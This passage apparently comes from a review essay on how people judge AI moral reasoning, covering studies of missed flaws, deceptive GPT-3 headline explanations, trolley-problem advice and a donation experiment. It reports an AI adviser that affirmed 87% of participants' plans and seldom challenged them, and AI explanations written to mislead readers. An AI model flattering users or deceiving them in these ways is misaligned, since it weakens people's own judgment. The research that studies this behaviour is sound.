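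The models may have done worse because of the irrelevant details, or because the published scenarios had been in their training data. Kilov and colleagues also say that differences in style may have influenced the raters. But if the ratings had depended only on polish, the models should have done equally well in both experiments.

### Why the scores disagree

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. A model can match people's verdicts for bad reasons, as the clerk's chatbot would if most people also thought she should keep quiet. RIET Lab tested whether 12 frontier models could apply moral principles to cases. Its follow-up experiments suggested that output format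 and task framing caused much of the low scoring.

These disagreements are partly about what counts as a fair test. It makes sense to prompt a model carefully and credit every relevant point when measuring what it is capable of. But to learn what readers will get, researchers need to score models' answers to ordinary questions, including what those answers leave out.

People who ask ordinary questions also choose which facts to include. Kilov and colleagues point out that writers of moral scenarios usually remove irrelevant detail and use words like "steal" or "lie" that signal what matters. The clerk would also emphasise some facts over others, but she has a stake in the answer. If she writes that a kind colleague made an honest mistake and has already fixed it, she draws attention to his interests and makes the households easy to miss. A test with neatly written scenarios provides little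 evidence of whether a model would notice the households in a message like hers.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Even so, polish wouldn't be a better sign of soundness. If 90% of a chatbot's moral arguments were sound, and it polished 95% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones, a polished argument would have a 90% chance of being sound, and so would an unpolished one. A reader would be right to trust most of its answers, but the prose wouldn't help her find the one in ten that was flawed.

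## Whether readers notice the flaws in AI moral reasoning

If a chatbot writes its sound and unsound arguments equally well, readers have to find the flaws in the reasoning themselves. Park and colleagues tested how often people find such flaws in moral arguments, in a study first posted in November 2025 and later revised.

### Planting a flaw

They took 400 scenarios from MORALISE, a public collection of moral situations that each combine a picture with a short description. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote step-by-step reasoning about each one, ending in a verdict such as "morally wrong". The researchers checked that this reasoning was complete, consistent and true to the picture, then planted one flaw in some of it:

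- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote such a sentence to deny its own claim, so that it clashed with an earlier step.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

The 800 participants were Americans doing paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw one scenario with its reasoning and verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the response.

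| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error (%) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | n/a |
| Omission | 39.4 | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 1.51 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 1.44 |

The d′ values can be calculated from the percentages, using the 15.5% who objected to clean reasoning as the false alarm rate. The d′ of 0.75 for omissions means that if readers compared reasoning with an omission to clean reasoning, they would judge the flawed one worse about 70% of the time. For contradictions the figure is about 86%, and guessing would give 50%. So readers were better than chance at spotting omissions, but six in ten of those who read one reported nothing wrong.

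Readers could check an invented detail against the picture and a contradiction against an earlier step, but an omission gave them no statement to check.

### When the verdict looks wrong

Some of the reasoning ended in the verdict that MORALISE's human annotators had given, and some in the opposite one. An appendix reports the results separately:

| Reasoning | Right verdict: error reported (%) | d′ | Wrong verdict: error reported (%) | d′ |
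|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | n/a | 27 | n/a |
| Omission | 31 | 1.3 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55 | 1.9 | 82 | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 51 | 1.8 | 78 | 1.4 |

Readers objected more often when the verdict was wrong, even to reasoning that had no flaws. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. In signal detection terms, disagreeing with the verdict lowered readers' threshold for objecting. Readers caught more omissions when the verdict was wrong, but they were worse at telling reasoning with an omission from reasoning without one.

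However, some of the 27% may have been right to object. Reasoning that starts from true premises and reaches the wrong moral verdict has probably gone wrong somewhere, perhaps by ignoring a consideration that the researchers hadn't counted as missing. If so, the d′ values for wrong verdicts are too low. The d′ values for right verdicts are also imprecise. If the participants were spread evenly, about 100 people read each combination, so 4% is about four people. Two more or two fewer would put d′ for omissions between about 1.1 and 1.6.

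If the clerk likes the idea of keeping quiet, she is more like the people who read a correct verdict, since they mostly agreed with it. They rated their agreement with reasoning without flaws at 5.86 out of 7 on average. They rarely objected without cause, but they missed 69% of the omissions.

### Agreement and trust after a missed flaw

Participants who reported a planted flaw rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 on average and their trust in the response at 1.99. Those who missed the flaw averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the 4.21 and 3.23 for reasoning with no planted flaw.

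Part of this gap comes from the verdicts. If the groups were of equal size, about 60% of the people who reported a flaw had seen a wrong verdict, compared with about 36% of those who missed it. People agreed much less with wrong verdicts whether or not they noticed a flaw. This difference in verdicts alone would account for nearly 0.6 of the 0.78 gap in agreement, but only about 0.4 of the 1.13 gap in trust. So noticing a flaw seems to go with distrusting the response more than with rejecting its verdict, which is reasonable because a bad argument can have a correct conclusion.

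Park and colleagues also counted the trials in which a participant missed the flaw and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. This happened in 27.5% of omission trials, 14.5% of contradiction trials and 13.0% of hallucination trials. The appendix, however, gives omission rates of 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong, which cannot average to 27.5%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but omissions have the highest rate in both sets of figures. The researchers warn of "blind trust", but participants' average trust rating was below the middle of the scale even for reasoning without flaws.

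### What a confident tone changed

Park and colleagues wrote each piece of reasoning in three tones by adding or removing words such as "might" and "definitely", which changed its length by only a word or two. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone hardly affected readers' agreement or trust. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes readers less likely to detect errors.

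The percentages for the three tones appear to include the clean reasoning, which had no flaw. Across the three kinds of flaw, readers reported an error 58% of the time on average, or 48% with the clean reasoning included. The average across the three tones is 46%, which fits only if the clean reasoning is counted. The margins of error, about six points either way, also fit a third of the whole sample better than a third of the people who read flawed reasoning. So some of the fall from 47.0% to 40.5% could come from readers objecting less often to the clean reasoning.

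A confident tone could have made readers less willing to object to anything, or less able to see what was wrong. Either effect can produce the same average. The table below shows what each explanation would predict for confident wording, using the overall results as a stand-in for the neutral tone. For simplicity, the second prediction assumes that readers' ability to spot flaws falls equally for all three kinds.

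| Errors reported (%) | Clean | Omission | Contradiction | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tones, observed | 15.5 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 47.6 |
| Confident tone only raises the threshold | 11 | 32 | 61 | 58 | 40.5 |
| Confident tone only lowers sensitivity | 15.5 | 30 | 60 | 57 | 40.5 |

The first explanation requires the threshold to rise by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the second requires d′ for omissions to fall from 0.75 to about 0.5. They predict almost the same results for flawed reasoning, so telling them apart depends on how often readers objected to clean reasoning in a confident tone. The first predicts 11% and the second 15.5%. Only about 67 people would have read clean reasoning in each tone, so that is a difference of three people, and the study was too small to settle the question.

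Other results in the paper are mixed. In a statistical model of the responses, confident wording multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.6. Park and colleagues call this a main effect, meaning that it holds across the kinds of reasoning. A higher threshold for reporting errors would lower the odds similarly for clean and flawed reasoning. In fact, the model's baseline is clean reasoning in a neutral tone, so with the usual coding the estimate would describe the effect on clean reasoning alone. But the paper's figure shows that tone had its largest effect on omissions, whereas a higher threshold should reduce reports of all three kinds of flaw by about the same amount. This suggests that readers also became somewhat less sensitive to omissions.

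Hedged wording may also have made people see errors that weren't there, as it seems to have done for the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. A reader who reads "might" several times may report an error because the author seems unsure of the argument.

### Asking another model to check

Readers who don't trust their own reading could paste the answer into a second chatbot to check it. Park and colleagues tried this with six models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each the same general question as the participants. Depending on the model, they caught 70 to 94% of contradictions, 50 to 88% of hallucinations and 30 to 68% of omissions.

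Repeating the question doesn't help much. The researchers tested 50 pieces of reasoning of each kind, asking the checker about each one five times. The checker identified contradictions every time and hallucinations in 95.6% of attempts, but omissions in only 28.4%. If every omission had the same 28.4% chance of detection on each attempt, the checker would have caught about 81% of them at least once. It caught only 42% and missed the rest all five times.

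The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. In a separate test, the researchers compared three prompts. The first was only a question about whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the second added definitions of the three kinds of flaw, and the third was an instruction to look for a missing premise that the verdict needed.

| Prompt | Clean reasoning flagged (%) | Omissions caught (%) | d′ for omissions | Contradictions caught (%) | Hallucinations caught (%) |
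|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20 | 31 | 0.3 | 75 | 82 |
| Definitions of the flaws | 20 | 79 | 1.6 | 98 | 99 |
| Search for a missing premise | 50 | 90 | 1.3 | 82 | 80 |

When asked the general question, the checker was worse than the participants at spotting omissions. Adding definitions improved it greatly without causing more false alarms. The checker caught the most omissions when told to search for a missing premise, but it also wrongly flagged half of the clean reasoning and became worse at finding other flaws.

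The checker's usefulness depends on how common omissions are. Suppose one answer in four contains an omission and the rest are sound. With the definitions, an answer the checker flags has about a 57% chance of containing an omission. With the instruction to search for a missing premise, the chance is about 38%, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Park and colleagues also point out that what a checker catches depends on whether its user already suspects that kind of flaw, and the flaws that most need catching are the ones nobody has thought of. The participants had only the general question, and the researchers did not test whether definitions would help people as much.

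Park and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label the errors in explanations that the six models had written without any planted flaws. Omissions were the most common, and the researchers conclude that models most often commit the flaw people notice least. That conclusion depends heavily on the labels. In a further check, GPT-5.2 found errors in 19 to 26% of its own explanations, depending on the prompt used to generate them. But with the same labelling prompt, it also found errors in 20% of clean reasoning, so sound explanations could have produced similar numbers. Two people reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed 92% of the time, which is some reassurance. The ranking of the errors is probably more reliable than their measured frequencies.

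### Omissions that a reader can fill in

The researchers created each omission by removing a step that had supported the verdict. In the billing answer, this would be like deleting "he has fixed the tariff". The clerk already knows he has, so she can supply the missing premise without thinking, and the argument works as well as before. Some participants may also have supplied the missing steps themselves.

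Restoring what the researchers had deleted would usually make the argument stronger, whereas mentioning the households would count against the verdict. The 39.4% therefore measures how often people notice a missing step in a one-sided argument, not how often they would think of a person the argument has ignored. Thinking of that person could be harder, because the text has no gap to notice. It could also be easier for a reader who knows the people involved, as the clerk may know some of the customers by name.

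The planted flaws may also differ from those in ordinary AI answers. Each piece of reasoning contained one clear flaw, but a real answer can have several less obvious ones. Wen and colleagues found that a model's mistakes became subtler when they trained it on human feedback, so planted flaws may be easier to catch than those that remain after training.

It is less clear whether the participants noticed more flaws or fewer than ordinary users would. They were doing a paid task and had no stake in the scenarios. The median time was 6.8 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under a minute. But the question about errors told participants there might be one, and ordinary users don't get that prompt. Since each participant judged only one case, the study also can't show whether some people are consistently good at spotting flaws, or whether practice helps. Park and colleagues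 suggest that future studies use scenarios without pictures, which would be closer to most requests for advice.

### Evidence that readers respond to logic

People seem to notice some bad arguments, even when the topic is unfamiliar. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw feedback from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and could change their rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", and others also saw a reason. Some of the feedback was deceptive, calling true headlines false or false ones true.

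A few sentences of explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a deceptive label with an explanation lowered belief by 0.72 points more than the label alone did.

Danry and colleagues then compared valid and invalid deceptive explanations. An explanation was valid if the label had to be correct whenever the explanation was true. It would be invalid, for example, to argue that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis because it produces some greenhouse gas. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, which removed most of the persuasive effect of adding an explanation. The researchers suggest that some people noticed that the reason did not support the label.

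The results for true headlines fit that account less well. The AI argued that these headlines were false, so people who saw through an invalid argument should have believed the headline more. Instead, belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower when the explanation was invalid. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was almost the same size as the effect on false headlines and in the same direction. Invalid explanations may have made people less likely to believe a headline, whatever the AI was arguing. The study also used only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation each, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and some of the difference in belief may come from the headlines' subjects.

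People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though self-rated knowledge may just reflect overconfidence. People who did better on a short test of cognitive reflection, the disposition to check a first answer before accepting it, were not significantly more resistant either.

### Other people's arguments and one's own

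In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked 237 people to choose answers to five short logic problems and explain each choice. Participants then saw the problems again, with an answer and argument that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants that they had chosen an answer they hadn't, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's.

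About half of the participants later said they had noticed. Among those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument, as did 58% in a second experiment with 174 people. They rejected their arguments for invalid answers more often than those for valid ones (66% against 41% in the first experiment, and 69% against 43% in the second). In both experiments, d′ is about 0.65, close to the 0.75 for omissions in the study by Park and colleagues. The tasks are too different to conclude much from this similarity, but in both studies readers responded to the quality of the reasoning to some extent.

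Participants in the second experiment gave a quick answer to each problem and then had to justify it. Most kept their answer, and they were no more likely to abandon an invalid answer than a valid one. Explaining their own answers did little to improve them, but participants' answers did improve when they read the same arguments presented as someone else's.

Discover Magazine's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises a doubt about these results because the analysis left out the people who noticed the switch, and they tended to have done well on the problems. Some of those who remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. But careless reading alone wouldn't explain why they rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones.

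If people are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own, they should read a chatbot's answer fairly critically, because they didn't write it. The source might also matter less than one would think. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how much effort people put into understanding the reasons, but that, with the same effort, people judge the reasons alike whoever gives them. In a test by Trouche, Shao and Mercier, whether people highly trusted or distrusted the source made no apparent difference to how they evaluated equally strong arguments. A confident tone might work in the same way as status. If it leads people to put in less effort, it would make them worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and not just less ready to find fault.

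In the experiments with logic problems, participants believed they had given a different answer, so they were reading an argument against their own position, which matters for the clerk. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most of the arguments for it and were poor at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The results from Park and colleagues only partly match this. Readers objected less when the verdict was right, but they were apparently better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. The disputed false alarms on wrong verdicts may explain that difference.

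The clerk hasn't decided what to do when she asks the chatbot. If she hopes it will suggest having a private word with her colleague, and it does, she is reading the chatbot's argument for a conclusion she already likes. She would probably read it more critically if she had already decided to report her colleague.

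## Whether eloquent justification is what makes people follow AI moral advice

If the clerk reads the chatbot's answer and then says nothing about her colleague, the answer's reasons and wording may have persuaded her. Or she may have wanted permission to keep quiet, and a one-line reply would have been enough. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to vary the justification and see whether people's decisions change. Most studies of AI moral advice have only asked people to rate the advice, and the ratings tend to be high.

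### How readers rate moral advice from a model

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of university students. Sixty-eight students on an introductory philosophy course explained why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Some acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student explanation of each act and used GPT-4's first answer to the same question. Then 286 American adults read the explanations in pairs and said which was better on ten qualities. They weren't told that a computer wrote half of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

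On average, the pairs in which readers agreed more with GPT-4 outnumbered those in which they agreed more with the student by about two out of ten. GPT-4 led by about three pairs on intelligence and one on virtue, and had no lead on compassion.

Aharoni and colleagues only partly controlled for length and style. They corrected the grammar in both sets of answers, cut phrases like "In my opinion", and told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters because its original answers were much longer. Its new answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers, and length alone can raise ratings. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues had already acknowledged that style and content may be hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a passage means.

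*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Laypeople who didn't know the source rated GPT-4o's advice above that of a representative sample of people on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness. According to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), GPT-4o's advantage also held against Appiah.

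Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would not drive the ratings. GPT-4's answers could still differ from Appiah's in length and in the points they covered.

The pilot study included 17 experts (clergy and academics), 69 business students and 100 online participants, none of whom knew who had written which advice. When they rated pieces of advice separately for usefulness from 1 to 7, GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same. When they had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4 57% of the time. The online participants preferred it most clearly, at nearly 60%. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

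The main experiment split 642 participants into three groups. Of those who saw only the dilemma, 72.6% said they would rather have advice from a human expert than from an AI. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when told who wrote each, and 46.3% did when not told. Meincke and colleagues conclude that people grow less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. Part of the first drop may come from the wording, because they asked the first group whose advice they would prefer to receive and the other two which advice was more useful, and someone can find a chatbot's advice useful but still want to hear from a person.

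None of these raters was asked to find flaws, and their ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind. In Aharoni and colleagues' robbery example, both passages condemn the robber, as readers presumably did already.

### Guessing who wrote it

A machine passes a Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Aharoni and colleagues ran a moral version after participants had rated the passages. They told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. Between 58% and 82% identified the computer's passage correctly, depending on the pair. Most participants said afterwards that the passages had differed in word choice and length.

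In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian (of Google DeepMind) and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. New participants then read about 46 answers each, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with davinci-003, both better than chance. Both models are several generations old, and the researchers say the figures need retesting on newer ones.

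Participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group. But the participants decided for themselves which answers came from an AI, and someone who finds an answer repellent may conclude for that reason that an AI wrote it. Experiments that assign the label avoid this problem. In the Wharton study, telling participants who wrote each answer moved preferences toward the human by only about seven percentage points.

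Participants mostly took short answers, typos and the word "I" as signs of a human author. These features did not reliably predict agreement, although the paper's abstract suggests they did. The analysis found only one significant link, between first-person wording and agreement in one set of answers.

Garcia and colleagues also tried to make the AI text seem more human by having GPT-3.5 cut each davinci-002 answer to one or two short sentences of simple language, with an occasional spelling mistake. Participants then guessed the source correctly less than 60% of the time. In the most emotionally difficult scenarios, where someone must personally harm one person to save others, they no longer preferred the AI's answers. The researchers think this probably means linguistic quality affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

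The evidence that eloquence explains people's preference for the AI answers is weak. The clear preference in those scenarios was for davinci-003, whose answers the researchers did not rewrite. The preference for davinci-002 was not statistically significant before the rewriting, so there was little to remove. Cutting an answer to 120 characters can also remove reasons as well as polish.

Davinci-003's verdicts may explain participants' agreement better than its prose does. It approved of the harmful act less often than people did, and verdicts made up half of the agreement score. Most people object to pushing a stranger to his death, so participants may have liked davinci-003 because it rejected the harmful act more often. They tended to disagree with answers containing words such as "lives" and "save", which often appear in arguments for the sacrifice, and to agree with answers containing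 "murder".

### Advice with the reasons taken out

*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested how opposite verdicts affect people's moral judgments. The researchers asked ChatGPT several times, with slightly different wording, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, the participant could switch the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it was to push a large stranger off a bridge.

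People's judgments moved toward whichever advice they had read, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. This happened whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice, but they can't all have been right, because the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

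The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. This weakens the result, because people who remembered the advice may also have been the ones it influenced most.

ChatGPT's answers contained arguments, so its fluent reasoning might have been what persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this in an experiment whose plan they had published in advance. They kept the bridge dilemma and two of the earlier answers, one for pushing the stranger and one against. Half of the participants read a full answer, and the other half read only the sentence with the recommendation. As before, the researchers told participants that the text came from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, although ChatGPT had written all of it. The table shows how many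 of the 1,269 participants in the analysis thought it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser named | Argument included | Advised to push (%) | Advised not to push (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 | 54 |

The gap measures how strongly the advice influenced people. The gaps are slightly smaller in the rows that include arguments, so there is no sign that the arguments added to that influence. None of the differences between advice with and without an argument was statistically significant.

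A study can also find no effect because it is too small. A rough calculation from these percentages, assuming equal groups, suggests that the argument changed the average gap by between minus 16 and plus 3 points, so a large boost from the argument is unlikely, at least for this dilemma and these texts.

Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it included an argument, but they followed it no more often. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated its plausibility 3.95 with the argument and 3.29 without it.

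### An escape from the dilemma

Krügel and colleagues explain this by the burden of a moral dilemma. Choosing between two bad options is unpleasant, so people accept any advice that lets them stop deliberating, then look for a justification. As evidence, the researchers cite the ratings of participants who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the same text as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 with the argument included). They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The researchers suggest that people who can't say they deferred to an authority tell themselves that the argument was good.

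The escape explanation is reasonable, but nobody measured whether participants felt burdened or relieved. Participants may have expected little of a chatbot and rated its advice as more plausible because it pleasantly surprised them. They may also have treated the advice as information about what sensible people think, or as a hint about what the researchers wanted. If the escape explanation is right, people should follow advice less on moral questions they find easy, but the experiment couldn't test this because it used only one question, a hard one.

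Removing the argument may also have taken away little that participants didn't already know. The question itself gives the main reason for pushing, that one death would save five people, and the main reason against it is obvious, so a participant who reads only "yes" or "no" can supply the rest. In the headline experiments by Danry and colleagues, by contrast, an explanation made a deceptive label more persuasive, perhaps because readers didn't already know why a headline might be false. Moral questions from ordinary life may be somewhere in between. The clerk knows her colleague meant well, but she might not have thought to ask whether the company refunds customers automatically. An answer that told her it does could give her a good reason to change her mind.

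The experiment provides even less evidence about the quality of prose. It compared advice with and without an argument, which was a few sentences that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. It didn't compare a plain argument with an elegant one, or a short answer with the several hundred words that current models typically write. If deleting every reason made no difference, polishing the reasons probably wouldn't have made much difference either, but only where the reasons were already obvious. Longer answers can also raise considerations that the reader had missed, or bury the recommendation among qualifications. Because everyone in the experiment received advice, it can't show how many people would have chosen to push the stranger without any.

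### Better ratings, similar donations

Participants lose nothing by saying that it is right to push an imaginary stranger, but Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave people a decision that could cost them money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those who had an adviser whether it was an AI or a person.

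| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Words the adviser wrote, on average | 525 | 65 | n/a |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | n/a |
| Average amount suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 | n/a |

Participants rated the AI as more convincing, more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, each by more than 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large gap. The AI also shared more facts about the charity and was much more likely to justify its recommendation. Yet the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance.

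The results do not rule out an effect from the AI's advice. Judging by the figures, it could have lowered the average donation by as much as about £10 or raised it by as much as about £1, compared with no advice. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the AI made no difference as if it made some. The evidence that the AI and the human advisers had the same effect is somewhat stronger, with a ratio of about five to one.

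Donations may have been similar because the AI and human advisers, when they named a sum, suggested almost the same amount. The AI would probably have suggested more if it had recommended what it chose on its own. When the researchers put the decision to it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it adjusted to the person it was advising and almost never challenged their plan. Advice that endorses what someone already intends to do changes little, however well written it is. People's first stated preference strongly predicted what they finally gave.

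The experiment recorded which advisers gave reasons, but it didn't test whether an eloquent case for giving more would raise donations. Participants whose adviser gave reasons for a recommendation changed their donation no more than the others. However, the researchers hadn't assigned advisers to give reasons, so other differences between the conversations could be hiding an effect.

The human side of the comparison was also imperfect, because only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they were talking to one. The results for donations and most of the ratings were the same among those who believed it.

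Participants said the AI had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisers had, but their donations showed no such difference. In the first trolley experiment, most participants denied that the advice had influenced them, although the data clearly showed an influence. People's own reports seem to be poor evidence of how much advice has influenced them.

### Rating, judging and acting

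In the trolley and donation experiments, people's judgments and choices seem to have followed the recommendation more than the quality of the justification. Opposite recommendations pushed judgments far apart, with or without reasons. Advisers who recommended similar sums got similar donations, although one wrote eight times as much. But ratings rose when the adviser gave an argument or was more thorough. The experiment on planted flaws partly fits this pattern, because a confident tone led readers to report fewer errors but hardly changed how much they agreed.

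Whether AI advice changes people's actions as well as their judgments is harder to assess. Unlike the trolley experiments, the donation experiment put real money at stake, had the advised participants state a plan before they heard any advice, and used a newer model, which usually supported that plan. Any of these differences could explain why advice changed judgments about the trolley but had no clear effect on donations. An experiment that assigned a chatbot to argue against people's plans, sometimes plainly and sometimes eloquently, would help to separate these explanations.

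Reasons seem to influence whom people want to consult. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured and gave reasons that matched those values. Another made the same recommendation for reasons the person cared less about. A third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite. Participants chose to consult this last adviser most often, 40% of the time. People may want an adviser who understands them but shows them another side.

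That preference weakened when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. Only 12% wanted none of the three for consulting, but 38% wanted none of them to act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire without asking people what they would do. Still, the results suggest that people can like an adviser's reasons without being willing to let it decide.

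So the polished answer might make the clerk think better of the chatbot and come back to it, without making her any more likely to keep quiet than the plain answer would. Both answers recommend having a private word, which is the advice she was hoping for. Eloquence could still affect her indirectly through the ratings used in training, since a reviewer can rate an elegant answer higher without following its advice.

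## Whether more time or a reflective mindset helps

The clerk could reread the chatbot's answer after lunch or sleep on it before acting on it, and most people would probably tell her to. Across nine studies in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*, people consistently preferred deliberation to intuition. The elaboration likelihood model also gives a reason to wait. People need both motivation and ability to weigh arguments, and being in a hurry reduces their ability. A pause should therefore make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reported this pattern for a moral argument in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with more people in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* and did not find the pattern.

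### A strong and a weak defence of the same act

The experiment used a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother at university, are travelling in France and decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping it secret makes them feel closer.

The story removes the usual reasons for objecting. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* describes how Haidt's team interviewed people about it. Most said it was wrong and gave about nine reasons each, such as the risk to any children. The interviewer answered every reason, but most people kept their verdict. Haidt concluded that intuition drives moral judgment, and that people mostly find their reasons afterwards. Paxton and colleagues chose the story because people's condemnation of it is emotional and resists argument.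 If time to think made people respond to arguments about this story, that would be good evidence that reflection can influence moral judgment.

Each participant read the story and then one of two defences of what Julie and Mark did, both about 115 words long. The strong defence is that disgust at incest probably evolved because children of siblings were less likely to survive. Since Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception, that reason doesn't apply to them, so disgust is not enough to justify calling what they did wrong. The weak defence is that siblings love each other and making love is the ultimate expression of love, so it makes perfect sense for siblings to do it. Its other points are that more love in the world is a good thing and that there is nothing wrong with trying something once.

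Some participants judged the act immediately and others only after extra time. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had the extra time. This is called a statistical interaction, because the effect of the argument's strength depended on the time.

*Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, an earlier report in Czech by Herec and colleagues, says the original had 142 participants and gives the size of the interaction as a partial η² of 0.04. This means that the interaction explained about 4% of the variation in ratings that was left after allowing for the separate effects of time and argument. For four groups of equal size, that figure converts into the change in the gap between the strong and weak arguments, in standard deviations:

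change in gap = 4 × √(0.04 / 0.96) ≈ 0.8

Extra time widened the gap by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for a short pause. But with 142 people the estimate is very imprecise, and the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5 standard deviations.

The strong argument also has flaws. It relies on there being "no chance" of conceiving a child, but two kinds of contraception only make the chance very small. It also shows at most that disgust is a poor reason to condemn the act, and there may be better ones. The weak argument is much worse, because by its reasoning any two close friends should have sex. Participants rated the act and did not look for errors, so someone could spot the problem with the weak argument and still find the act acceptable. Every participant read a defence of the act, so the results can't show whether reflection made the strong argument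 more convincing or the weak one less convincing.

### The same experiment in Brno

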